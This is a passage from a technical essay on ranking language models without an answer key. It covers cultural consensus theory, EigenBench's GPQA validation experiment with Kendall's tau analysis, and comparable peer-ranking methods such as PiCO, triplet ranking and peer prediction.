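Anthropologists reached similar mathematics from another direction. A field researcher who asks villagers about illnesses knows neither the answers their culture would count as correct nor which villagers know them best. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed to infer both from agreement. Their measure of an informant is competence, D, the share of questions to which the informant knows the answer instead of guessing. With L options and no bias in the guesses, accuracy is D + (1 − D)/L, and two informants agree with probability

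P(agree) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

For four options, D equals (4a − 1)/3, and this becomes the agreement formula from the start of the section. Correcting each pair's agreement rate for guessing leaves the product D_i D_j.

Three informants are enough to solve for each one's competence. Suppose three people take a four-option test. The first and second agree on 61% of questions, the first and third on 55%, and the second and third on 47.5%. After correcting for guessing, the products of each pair's competences are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The square of the first person's competence is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the first person's competence is 0.8, and the other two are 0.6 and 0.5. These correspond to accuracies of 85%, 70% and 62.5%, calculated without an answer key.

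The same calculation fails badly on the shared-error example, which has a 60% judge, a 60% model that copies the judge's mistakes and an independent 80% model. It estimates accuracies of 98% for each of the two weaker models and 51% for the best one. The calculation can't reveal the error, because solving for three unknowns uses all three equations and leaves none to check the estimates.

Romney and colleagues assume that all informants share one set of correct answers, that they answer independently given those answers, and that the questions are equally hard. They report that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm in simulations, though they probably didn't simulate anything as extreme as the all-or-nothing case above.

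They also tested the method on questions with known answers, as Chang and colleagues later did with EigenBench. They gave 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those they computed from the answer key. The method also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It missed only the claim that an actor named Burton starred in *Spartacus*, which is false but which most of the students believed. With just four of the students, two of them weak, it still recovered 37 answers. On two multiple-choice university exams, the correlations between inferred and computed competence were 0.978 and 0.89.

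Romney and colleagues anticipated the objection that such tests succeed because the questions concern objective fact rather than "a shared cultural belief". They cited the two exams in response, but conceded that these were also objective classroom tests. The same objection applies to using GPQA to check a ranking of models on kindness.

Batchelder and Romney (1988) generalize the theory in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*. They show that for yes/no questions, agreement determines the key only up to a complete reversal, the same ambiguity that Goodin found in elections. They also calculate that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of true-or-false questions at 99% confidence. If the average is 0.5, 23 are needed. These groups are small, about the size of the groups of models in EigenBench, but the calculation assumes that informants' errors are independent.

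### Checking for a single standard

With four or more informants, there are more equations than unknowns, so the theory can be tested against the data. If the informants share one set of answers, a single list of competences should account for nearly all the agreement in the table, apart from chance. Romney and colleagues check this by comparing eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each successive list accounts for. The first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and every informant should have a positive value on the first list. For the general-knowledge test, the first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second was 2.71. Batchelder and Romney call the comparison a "mild goodness of fit test".

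Weller had asked townspeople in Guatemala to classify 27 diseases in two ways, as contagious or not and as needing a hot or a cold remedy. The idea of hot and cold remedies is well known in Latin America, and many writers had treated it as a shared cultural belief. The first four lists accounted for these shares of the variation:

| Question | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
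| Is it contagious? | 69% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Does it need a hot or a cold remedy? | 23% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The answers about contagion pass the check easily. For the answers about hot and cold remedies, two lists are almost equally important, and 11 of the 23 informants have negative values on the first. To see whether the town contained two separate cultures, Romney and colleagues reanalysed the 12 informants with positive values, but they found no common standard among those either. They concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although a method that always produced a ranking would still have named a most competent informant.

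Passing the check doesn't make the shared answers true. Seventeen of the 24 informants classified polio as not contagious, although it is. Since the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, its key almost certainly contains that error. The key is still right for an anthropologist who wants to learn what people in the town believe, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which diseases spread. Adding more informants from the same town would not correct the error.

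### When a group holds two standards

Parisi and colleagues worked out what happens when some raters share a different standard from the rest. They call this group a cartel and imagine that it is trying to steer the result away from the truth, but the mathematics is the same if its members are sincere. Describing the covariance table then takes two lists of numbers instead of one. If the two standards are unrelated, one eigenvector has zeros for the cartel and the other has zeros for everyone else. The ranking comes from the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue.

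That eigenvalue depends on the size of the group and on how consistently its members apply their standard. Suppose ten models decide whether responses are kind. Six treat kindness as reassurance and apply that standard with 80% balanced accuracy, while the other four treat it as candour and apply that standard with 95%. Each group's eigenvalue is proportional to the sum of (2π − 1)² over its members, where π is a member's balanced accuracy against the group's own standard. This gives 6 × 0.36 = 2.16 for reassurance and 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 for candour. The leading eigenvector would therefore rank the four models by how well they recognise candour and give the other six a score of zero. The smaller group determines the ranking because it is more consistent, which is a poor reason to adopt its definition of kindness. With a factual question, one could at least check afterwards whether that group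 was right.

The eigenvalues of EigenBench's trust matrix don't provide the same warning. The leading eigenvalue is always 1 because every row adds up to 1, and the others can be zero even when judges disagree. In the three-model example of the previous section, the other two are both zero, even though judge 1 ranks models 2 and 3 differently from the other two judges.

EigenBench comes closest to checking whether its judges share a standard when it chooses how many coordinates to use in fitting the verdicts. Fits with several coordinates often did best, which suggests that the judges' standards differ somewhat. The differences could still be minor, since a second coordinate can improve predictions even if it matters much less than the first.

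Neither kind of check can detect a bias that every judge shares, such as mistaking length for kindness. A single list would still account for the judges' agreement, and the models that most prefer long answers could come out as the most competent.

### What a question about values lacks

Although they differ in detail, the classical results rest on three common conditions:

- **One correct answer.** Each question has a single right answer, the same for every judge.
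- **Judges better than chance.** Most judges, or the judges on average, lean towards the right answer instead of away from it.
- **Independent errors.** Once we know the right answer, one judge's mistake tells us nothing about another's.

On a science exam, the first condition holds except for the occasional faulty question, and researchers can use the answer key to measure how well the other two hold. The first condition fails for questions about values, at least where competent judges can reasonably disagree. The other two then lose their usual meaning, because both describe how judges relate to a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. Goodin likewise says Condorcet's good news for democracy depends on there being "true propositions" to find in politics.

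The founders of cultural consensus theory drew the same boundary. Romney and colleagues exclude "idiosyncratic preferences" from their method. Batchelder and Romney write that subjective items have no single key, and they point to methods that group respondents and describe each group's opinions. Peer prediction, a newer family of methods, scores answers by how well they help predict other people's answers. The section on other label-free rankings covers its theorems.

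The theory can still apply to kindness if a standard shared by a group of judges replaces the correct answer. Whether the group has such a standard is an empirical question. It almost certainly does for a reply that mocks a grieving user, but perhaps not for the two responses to the would-be novelist. If the judges share a standard and their departures from it are independent, their agreement can show which models apply it most reliably. But that standard would be the models' own, just as the key from Guatemala was the town's, and people would still have to decide whether it is what they mean by kindness.

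## The GPQA experiment

Chang and colleagues tested peer ranking on GPQA, where the models already had published scores. They removed everything about values from EigenBench, ran the rest on 15 models and compared the resulting ranking with those scores. The two rankings agree well across the whole list but much less well among the stronger models.

### From prose to letters

The 15 models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a GPQA score of 30.8%, to Grok 3 Mini, with 84.0%. As in the kindness ranking, every model is both a candidate and a judge. Each candidate picks one of the four options for each of the 448 questions. A judge then gets a question and the options that two candidates picked, and chooses between the two options. If both candidates picked the same option, the comparison counts as a tie regardless of the judge's choice.

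The judge receives no constitution and no answer key. Chang and colleagues point out that judges with the key would all give the same verdicts, and the calculation would return the known scores. Without the key, each judge has to rely on its own judgment of the correct answer. The later calculations are the same as for kindness.

This judge has to choose a candidate even when it rates both answers as wrong. If two candidates are right 80% and 60% of the time and err independently, they pick the same option on about 51 of 100 questions. On another 44, exactly one of them is right, so a judge with some scientific knowledge can tell them apart. On the remaining 5, they pick different wrong options, and the verdict only shows which wrong answer the judge favors. For the two weakest models in the experiment, that last figure would be 28 in 100, more than a third of the comparisons that don't end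 in a tie.

Ties also mean something different here, because they depend only on the candidates, not on the judge. By the agreement formula from the theory section, the two highest-scoring models would tie on about 66% of questions and the two lowest-scoring on about 26%. The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model can't reproduce this difference, because it assigns the same tie probability to any two evenly matched candidates for a given judge. This mismatch probably distorts the spacing of the trust scores more than their order.

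### The two rankings

The table lists the models by GPQA score. The last two columns show each model's EigenBench trust score and its rank by that score.

| Place by GPQA score | Model | GPQA score | Trust score | Place by trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 0.0737 | 3 |
| 2 | Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 | 77.5% | 0.0756 | 2 |
| 3 | Kimi K2 0905 | 75.8% | 0.0681 | 8 |
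| 4 | Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct | 72.9% | 0.0758 | 1 |
| 5 | Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 0.0735 | 4 |
| 6 | DeepSeek V3 0324 | 68.4% | 0.0706 | 6 |
| 7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.6% | 0.0679 | 9 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 0.0717 | 5 |
| 9 | Llama 4 Scout | 57.2% | 0.0686 | 7 |
| 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 51.5% | 0.0651 | 11 |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 50.5% | 0.0660 | 10 |
| 12 | Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 49.0% | 0.0627 | 12 |
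| 13 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 41.7% | 0.0595 | 13 |
| 14 | GPT-4o Mini | 40.2% | 0.0531 | 14 |
| 15 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 0.0481 | 15 |

Fifteen models make 105 pairs. The two rankings put 93 of them in the same order and 12 in opposite orders, so

tau = (93 − 12)/105 = 1 − 24/105 = 0.77.

There are about 1.3 trillion ways to order 15 models. Of these, 6,574,987 have 12 or fewer reversed pairs, so a random order would do this well about once in 200,000 tries. The trust scores have an ordinary correlation of 0.91 with the GPQA scores, close to the 0.93 in Romney and colleagues' general-knowledge test.

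Chang and colleagues call the result remarkable and stress that it is "far more aligned with the ground truth than a random ordering", although the method did not use the answer key. Their view is partly justified, because the experiment could have failed. The average model in the group scores only about 60%, and weak judges with shared errors can push a ranking towards the worse candidates. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the result, and the judges' answers clearly contain information about which models answer science questions better.

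### Where the errors are

Chang and colleagues do not analyse where the two rankings differ, so the following figures are calculated from their published table. The same nine models are at the top of both rankings, and the bottom four are in the same order in both. Of the 12 reversed pairs, 11 are among the top nine. The other is Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 3.3, whose GPQA scores are one point apart.

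Among the top nine models, 11 of 36 pairs are reversed and tau is 0.39. Of the 362,880 ways to order nine models, 32,692 have 11 or fewer reversed pairs, so a random order would do at least as well about 9% of the time. That is too often to rule out chance by the usual statistical standards. Among the top five, half of the ten pairs are reversed, so tau is zero.

Kimi K2 accounts for five of the reversed pairs. It is third by GPQA score and eighth by trust score, behind Llama 4 Scout, which scores almost 19 points lower on GPQA. Without Kimi K2, tau rises to 0.85 for the remaining 14 models and to 0.57 for the other eight of the top nine. A random order of eight models would reach 0.57 about 3% of the time. Dropping the worst case can always improve a result, so these figures only show how much tau depends on one model.

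Kimi's low place has at least three possible explanations. Kimi may have answered less accurately in this experiment than in the run behind its published score, perhaps because it had less room to work through each problem before choosing a letter. It may have got questions right that most of the judges got wrong. Or the judges may have made the same mistakes and so favoured candidates that also made them. In the first case, the lower ranking would be correct. Chang and colleagues could largely settle this by marking Kimi's recorded answers.

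The last explanation also fits some of the other errors. The two models with the highest trust scores are both from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, while Grok and Kimi, which fell behind them, have no other models from their families in the group. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has two others from its family and still lost two places, so shared family can't explain every error.

Errors also become rarer as the gap between two models grows:

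| Difference in GPQA score | Pairs | Reversed | In the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 13 | 4 | 69% |
| 5 to 10 points | 19 | 5 | 74% |
| 10 to 20 points | 31 | 3 | 90% |
| More than 20 points | 42 | 0 | 100% |

EigenBench behaved like a useful but imprecise measure. It never ranked a model above one that scored more than 20 points higher on GPQA. It was much less reliable for differences of 5 to 10 points, which would matter to someone choosing between two similar models. The percentages are rough, because many pairs share models and two of the three errors in the third row involve Kimi.

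The trust scores of the models in seventh, eighth and ninth place differ by only about 1%, and those of the top two by even less. Chang and colleagues give margins of error for their kindness scores but not for the trust scores, so we can't tell which places would change if they collected the verdicts again.

### Where the GPQA scores come from

Chang and colleagues took the scores they treat as the right answer from a public leaderboard, LLM Stats' *GPQA*, rather than calculating them from their own candidates' answers. The leaderboard page describes the 448-question set, but in June 2026 it listed 221 results as self-reported and none as verified. Developers usually report scores on the smaller Diamond set, and at least some of the scores in the table appear to be Diamond scores.

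For example, NVIDIA's *llama-3.3-70b-instruct* page, which carries Meta's description of the model, lists Llama 3.3 at 50.5% on Diamond, the same as in the table. The page also lists Llama 3.1 70B at 48.0%, but the table has 41.7%, so the table's score must come from a different set of questions or a different way of running the test. The leaderboard therefore seems to combine results that are not strictly comparable.

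The score for Grok 3 Mini, the top model, is even less certain. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) labels its GPQA results "Diamond" and gives an early version of the model 66.2% with reasoning turned off, meaning it did not work through each question at length before answering. The larger Grok 3 scores 84.6% with reasoning on, so the 84.0% for Grok 3 Mini in the table probably also comes from a run with reasoning. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 Mini at 76% on Diamond. The three scores for Grok 3 Mini differ by up to 18 points, more than the gap between first and sixth place in the table.

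The overall result hardly depends on which of these scores we use. With 76%, Grok would drop to second place, the number of reversed pairs would fall from 12 to 11, and tau would rise from 0.77 to 0.79. With 66.2%, Grok would drop to sixth, the number of reversed pairs would rise to 13, and tau would fall to 0.75. Using 48.0% for Llama 3.1 would change nothing, because the model would still be thirteenth.

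The order within the top nine is less certain. On Diamond's 198 questions, the difference between two models that score around 75% has a standard error of roughly four points from chance alone. Four of the 12 reversed pairs are less than five points apart, so the peers' order could be the correct one in those cases. Noise in the reference scores usually lowers the agreement between two rankings, so EigenBench may have recovered the true order somewhat better than 0.77 suggests. Chang and colleagues could find out just by marking the letters they collected against GPQA's answer key. This would also ensure that both rankings were based on the same answers to the same questions.

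### How the choice of models affects tau

A tau of 0.77 sounds precise, but it depends heavily on which models are in the group. These are further calculations from the published table:

| Models included | GPQA scores | Reversed pairs | tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31% to 84% | 12 of 105 | 0.77 |
| Top 12 | 49% to 84% | 12 of 66 | 0.64 |
| Top 9 | 57% to 84% | 11 of 36 | 0.39 |
| Top 5 | 70% to 84% | 5 of 10 | 0 |

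The verdicts and the trust scores are the same in every row. Tau falls because leaving out the weaker models removes the easy pairs. Adding five models even weaker than GPT-3.5 Turbo, all ranked correctly at the bottom, would raise tau to 0.87, although the method would be no better at ordering the original 15.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied this problem across more than 40 benchmarks. Researchers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models in a similar order to an established one. Perlitz and colleagues found that the result depends on several choices that researchers tend to make arbitrarily, including which models to compare. Two benchmarks agreed less on models adjacent in rank than on the same number of models drawn at random from the whole range. For one pair of benchmarks, tau varied from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending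 on the number of models compared. They also report that different benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

They recommend using at least ten models, choosing them at random, and reporting the agreement for small groups of neighbouring models as well as for the whole list. They implemented these recommendations in a software package called BenchBench. The GPQA experiment has enough models, but Chang and colleagues picked them for their spread and reported only the agreement for the whole list. Tau for every group of five neighbours in their table ranges from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, with an average of 0.53.

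An experiment on GPQA shows how misleading a single tau can be. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested how well a few questions from a benchmark can reproduce the ranking from all of them. Using ten questions chosen by the best method they tried, they could correctly order two models about six points apart at least 80% of the time, both on GPQA and on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Yet tau was 0.43 on GPQA and 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard. The likely reason is that the 470 models' scores were closer together on GPQA, where they ranged from 21% to 45%, than on BIG-Bench Hard, where they ranged from 25% to 75%.

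By the same 80% standard, EigenBench could order models that were about ten points apart, though this comparison is rough because it rests on 15 models and on leaderboard scores. If the models' errors were independent, marking about 40 randomly chosen questions with the answer key would rank these 15 models equally well, with an average tau of 0.76. The peer judgments on 448 questions therefore recovered a real signal, but a small sample of marked answers could match it.

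There is also no agreed threshold for a high tau. Perlitz and colleagues mention earlier studies that used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 for rank correlation, and the GPQA result falls between them. They suggest instead comparing a benchmark's agreement with a reference to how well other benchmarks of the same kind agree with that reference.

A high tau also doesn't show that two rankings measure the same thing. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a tau of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. That is slightly higher than the agreement between EigenBench and GPQA. Perlitz and colleagues warn against assuming that benchmarks that agree measure the same thing, since strong models tend to be strong at many tasks. A peer ranking could therefore come close to the GPQA order by picking up general ability, even if it barely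 reflects knowledge of science in particular. This may not matter much for GPQA, but a kindness ranking that mostly picked up general ability would be measuring the wrong thing.

More verdicts would help with only some of the errors. *STRABLE* (2026) proves that the expected disagreement between two equally large benchmarks shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate that eventually depends only on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. In the GPQA table, several neighbours are less than two points apart, so their order would be the last to settle. The proof concerns chance differences between samples. If the judges consistently prefer a wrong answer, more verdicts will make the ranking more stable without correcting the error.

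### Comparisons harder than a random order

The odds of one in 200,000 show that EigenBench did better than someone who knew nothing about the models would, but they don't show that it can do much more than sort the models into three groups. Someone who correctly sorted them into a top five, a middle five and a bottom five, then guessed the order within each group, would get an average tau of 0.71 and would match or beat EigenBench's 0.77 about 24% of the time.

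Other researchers have used baselines that are harder to beat than a shuffled list, and therefore more informative. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, compares its ranking of 12 models with their results on real changes. It also tests two readily available orderings against those results. Sorting the models by price puts 67% of pairs in the right order. LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, is right for 60% of the pairs in which it lists both models. The benchmark's own ranking did better than either.

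On GPQA, EigenBench put 89% of pairs in the right order, but sorting the 15 models from newest to oldest does almost as well. That ordering reverses about 13 to 15 pairs, depending on whether we date the models from their previews or their full releases, which gives a tau between 0.70 and 0.75. Newer models tend to know more science, and this group includes models released years apart. EigenBench's success is still interesting because it used only the models' answers, not their release dates. But sorting by date requires no questions at all, and EigenBench's small advantage over it probably doesn't mean anything.

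Chang and colleagues also did not compare EigenBench with simpler ways of combining the same answers. The simplest is to treat the most popular answer to each question as correct and score every model against it. Another is to count how often each model agrees with the others. The classical methods from the theory section are also natural candidates. If scoring against the most popular answers also gave a tau of 0.77, the result would support peer agreement in general but give no particular reason to use EigenBench. If it gave 0.85, that would mean EigenBench had discarded useful information.

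Such comparisons would need only 6,720 answers, because each model has to answer each question only once. EigenBench could require up to 705,600 verdicts (15 judges × 105 pairs × 448 questions), although it uses only a sample and doesn't need a judge when the answers match.

It is also unclear whether weighting the judges affected the ranking. Equal weights would give each of the 15 judges 0.0667, while the final weights range from 0.0481 to 0.0758. Compared with equal weights, only about 4.5% of the total weight moves from the bottom six judges to the top nine. A shift that small could swap models with nearly identical trust scores, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo comes last. Without a ranking based on equal weights, the experiment gives no evidence that the eigenvector step, which distinguishes EigenBench from a plain average, improved the order.

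Chang and colleagues write that they hope to examine the GPQA result further. The most useful checks on the result itself would be to mark the candidates' answers and to try equal weights and a majority vote. They have already collected the data for these checks.

### Answering and judging as the same task

The GPQA experiment tested whether the calculations that follow judging can turn many imperfect verdicts into a sensible order. On GPQA, a judge compares two answer choices instead of two pieces of prose, so the experiment didn't test whether judges understand a constitution, whether their reflections are sound, or whether they can ignore a response's length and style when judging its content. A kindness ranking seems most likely to go wrong at these steps.

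Using GPQA also made it easy to satisfy the premise that high-scoring models are better judges. A model that picks B when answering a GPQA question will usually prefer B when judging other models' answers. Both roles draw on the same knowledge, so a model that answers more questions correctly will almost automatically be a better judge. With kindness, a model can do well in one role and poorly in the other. It might write warm replies out of habit but fail to detect insincere warmth in another model's replies, while a blunt model might detect it at once.

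## Other label-free rankings tested against known orders

The tau of 0.77 on GPQA comes from one experiment with one group of models. Several other teams have ranked language models without an answer key and compared the result with an order they already trusted. Some based that order on accuracy or reference texts, which makes their tests similar to the GPQA experiment. Others used human votes on which of two responses is better. These votes are closer to a ranking of values, since voters can reasonably disagree, but it is less clear what agreement with them means.

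### Spotting the worst of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) builds a ranking method on the idea that an expert and a fairly knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. It takes three models at a time and has each one judge the other two. If two of them prefer each other to the third, the method ranks the third as the worst. A judge doesn't have to state a preference, because the method can instead compare the judge's own answer with the other two and count the closer one as its choice.

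Dhurandhar and colleagues prove a condition under which this must work. Call the three accuracies a, b and c, from best to worst, and let m be the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. The third model is certain to lose both votes if

c < a + b − 1 − m

The two better models are both right on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, so they agree at least that often. The worst model can agree with either of them on at most c + m. This condition is hard to meet. The two best models in the GPQA experiment have published scores of 84.0% and 77.5%, so even if no two models ever shared a wrong answer, the guarantee would cover only third models that score below 61.5%. If the two better models score 50% each, it covers no third model. The method often succeeds even when the guarantee doesn't apply.

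To rank a longer list, a fast version of the method repeatedly removes the worst of three models. A slower version uses every possible triplet and gives each judge a reputation, the share of other models it beats. It weights the votes by reputation, recalculates the reputations and repeats until they stop changing, much as EigenBench does with trust scores.

The main test ranked groups of 5 to 15 models, drawn from a pool of 40, on their news summaries. Each judge favoured whichever of two summaries shared more two-word sequences with its own. The reference order used the same kind of count, but compared each model's summaries with a reference summary for each article. The slower version scored about 0.88 on rank-biased overlap, which measures agreement between two rankings from 0 to 1 and gives extra weight to the top of the list. A simpler method, which pooled all the summaries and treated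 their most common fragments as the reference text, scored about 0.80.

These figures are not comparable with tau, because even a random order would score well above zero on this measure. Both orders depend on word overlap, so the test shows that other models' summaries can replace a reference summary, not that models can judge summaries. The triplet method lost its advantage over the simpler one when a group contained only models of similar quality.

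Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions using simulated models with known accuracies. It did very badly on questions with two options, where a weak judge often shares a wrong answer with another weak model and so ranks that model higher. With more options it did well, but so did scoring every model against the most popular answer, a comparison that the GPQA experiment lacks. When the best model was right half the time, the slower triplet version of the method scored 0.83 and the popular-answer method scored 0.82. When the best model was right 90% of the time, both scored 0.98. The triplet version did have an advantage when the team added random errors to the comparisons between answers, since the most popular answer then became unreliable sooner.

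One small test compared the triplet method with human judgments of values. A team had fine-tuned three versions of a model towards different moral objectives and asked three people to pick the best of four responses to each of 100 prompts. The triplet method ranked the same models first and last as the annotators did but swapped the middle two, giving a tau of 0.67, which is easy to reach by chance with only four models.

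*ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) also builds a reference answer from the models' own output. Each response has to contain a direct answer, a step-by-step explanation and supporting evidence. The method checks whether responses follow this format and how similar they are in meaning, then builds a consensus answer from the most reliable models and uses it to refine the ranking. Zhang and colleagues report better results than majority voting, triplet ranking and peer review. They aim to reward coherent reasoning instead of correctness, but several models can give coherent arguments for the same mistake.

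### Learning how much each judge should count

*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same premise as EigenBench, that better models are also better judges. Five randomly chosen judges compare each pair of responses. A candidate's score is the sum of its wins, each multiplied by the judge's weight. The method then adjusts the weights to maximize their correlation with the scores. An eigenvector like EigenBench's would give a perfect correlation, because it makes weights and scores proportional, but other solutions can too. Finally, the method removes the lowest-scoring judges one at a time until 60% of the judges are gone.

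The test used 15 models from 2023, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to LLaMA-13B. The main reference was a ranking from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where visitors compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. Ning and colleagues also report what happens with simpler ways of combining the verdicts. They count reversed pairs out of 105, which converts directly to tau:

| How the verdicts were combined | Reversed pairs | tau |
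|---|---|---|
| One judge alone (average over judges) | 38.8 | 0.26 |
| All judges, equal weights | 24 | 0.54 |
| All judges, weights falling steadily with human rank | 23 | 0.56 |
| All judges, learned weights | 18 | 0.66 |
| Learned weights, weakest judges removed | 12 | 0.77 |

Pooling the judges brought the largest improvement, and weighting them unequally helped further. If the method worked simply because better models judge better, weights based on the true ranking should have helped a good deal, but they removed only one reversed pair (third row). Those weights may have decreased too gradually from the best judges to the worst, leaving mediocre judges with too much influence. That would also explain why dropping nine of the fifteen judges helped so much.

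If so, EigenBench's weights may have been too even to matter on GPQA, where the most trusted judge had less than twice the weight of the least trusted. But the figure of 12 may make the full method look slightly better than it is. Ning and colleagues plot the number of reversed pairs against the number of judges removed. If they chose 60% after seeing that curve, they partly fitted the method to the human ranking. On two other collections of human judgments, the full method reversed 14.5 and 17 pairs, compared with 22 with equal weights.

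Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate how reliable each judge is without using its score as a candidate. Each candidate i has a quality s_i, and each judge k has a sensitivity γ_k (gamma). The probability that judge k prefers i to j is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k (s_i − s_j)))

In one experiment, the most sensitive judge, a version of Kimi K2, had a γ of 3.5, and the least sensitive, a DeepSeek model, had a γ of 0.05. If two candidates differ in quality by 0.5, the Kimi judge picks the better one 85% of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51%. The DeepSeek judge's verdicts are almost random, so they hardly affect the result.

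This is close to EigenBench with a single coordinate, where all judges share one order and differ only in how strongly they hold to it. The method has no eigenvector step, and the judges don't have to be candidates, so it doesn't need to assume that kind models are good judges of kindness. Xu and colleagues instead require every judge's sensitivity, γ, to be positive, because the verdicts would fit equally well if all the qualities and sensitivities changed sign. A judge with the opposite view of kindness from everyone else would therefore get a γ near zero and look like a careless judge. They warn that γ measures how sharply a judge follows the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct. They also assume that judges err independently.

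In simulations where judges differed in sensitivity, ignoring the differences biased the ranking, and collecting more verdicts shrank the margins of error around the wrong values. On Chatbot Arena data for 20 models, with 10 models as judges, the method's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 when all judges had equal weight. Spearman's correlation also runs from 1 to −1, but it uses the squared differences between each model's positions in the two rankings. With 20 models, 0.9955 means that two or three of the 190 pairs were reversed.

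Xu and colleagues point out that their method ranks GPT-4 first, as most people would have at the time, while equal weights put it third behind two Claude models. But their method scores GPT-4 at 0.728 and Claude v1 at 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the scores are too close to show which model is better. In another test, they mixed six weak judges with two strong ones. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with the reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but that reference was produced by the weighted method itself on the full data, so the comparison favors weighting.

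### Judges that rank all the answers at once

In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each judge ranks all the anonymous responses to a question, including its own. Voting rules then combine these rankings. The most successful was the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the order that reverses the fewest pairs in total across the judges' rankings. If three judges rank three responses ABC, BAC and CAB, the order ABC reverses 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 pairs, and no other order reverses fewer.

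The six models, three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models, were much closer in ability than the groups in the previous tests. Gao and colleagues averaged the results over all the questions in each test and compared the final order with Chatbot Arena's. They also ranked the models by accuracy and compared that order with the Arena's.

| Test | tau between peer ranking and human votes | tau between accuracy and human votes |
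|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| GPQA | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Creative writing | 0.87 | no answer key |

Six models form only 15 pairs, so 0.87 means one reversed pair and 0.73 means two. A random order would reverse two or fewer pairs about 3% of the time. Gao and colleagues write that the peer ranking is closer to human preference than accuracy is on every benchmark, but the table shows that accuracy is closer on MMLU.

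The GPQA row uses the same benchmark as the EigenBench experiment. Here the models wrote full solutions to 50 questions, and the judges ranked the solutions. The judges must have responded to something besides whether the final answer was right, perhaps clarity or the quality of the reasoning. Otherwise their ranking would have matched the accuracy ranking. The peer ranking reverses two pairs of the human order and the accuracy ranking reverses about five, so the two must differ on at least about three pairs, which puts the tau between them at roughly 0.6 at most. In the EigenBench experiment the judges had little chance to consider clarity or reasoning, because they saw only the chosen options.

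Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. The average tau between the combined ranking and the Arena order was 0.50 on GPQA and 0.42 on creative writing, and tau was as low as −0.60 on some writing prompts. These disagreements aren't necessarily errors, since a model that people generally prefer can still write a poor story. But they mean the 0.87 for creative writing depends on averaging over about a hundred prompts.

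Most of the voting rules gave similar results. On GPQA questions, the mean tau was 0.42 for the simple average of ranks and 0.50 for Kemeny-Young. The exception was instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and had a mean tau of −0.05. EigenBench's trust matrix also relies on first choices, but it estimates them from many comparisons, whereas a single vote can change the result of an instant runoff among six judges.

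Gao and colleagues also checked whether models favour themselves. On a set of general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 3.0 on average, while the other five models ranked it 3.9. After Kemeny-Young aggregation, its place was 3.98 with the self-rankings included and 4.02 without them. In a group of six, then, the other judges can largely cancel out a model's bias towards itself, but not a bias they all share.

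### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Economists developed peer prediction to reward people for honest reports that nobody could check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. The method measures how much one model's answer helps a separate model, the predictor, guess what another model said, without judging which answer is better.

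For each question, one participant is the source and another is the target. The predictor sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question and the source's answer. The program records the probability that the predictor assigns to the target's actual answer. It then repeats the procedure without showing anything from the source. The source's score is

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

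If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.60, the score is log(0.60/0.25) = 0.88, using natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.10, the score is −0.92. Every participant takes every role, and its final score is its average score as a source.

This method rewards information more than agreement. Someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, so a good answer helps predict weaker ones, but a poor answer is little help in predicting what a better-informed model will write. Participants can also answer in prose. Responses in these experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and most of the score came from the reasoning because it made up most of the text.

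### Why honesty pays, in theory

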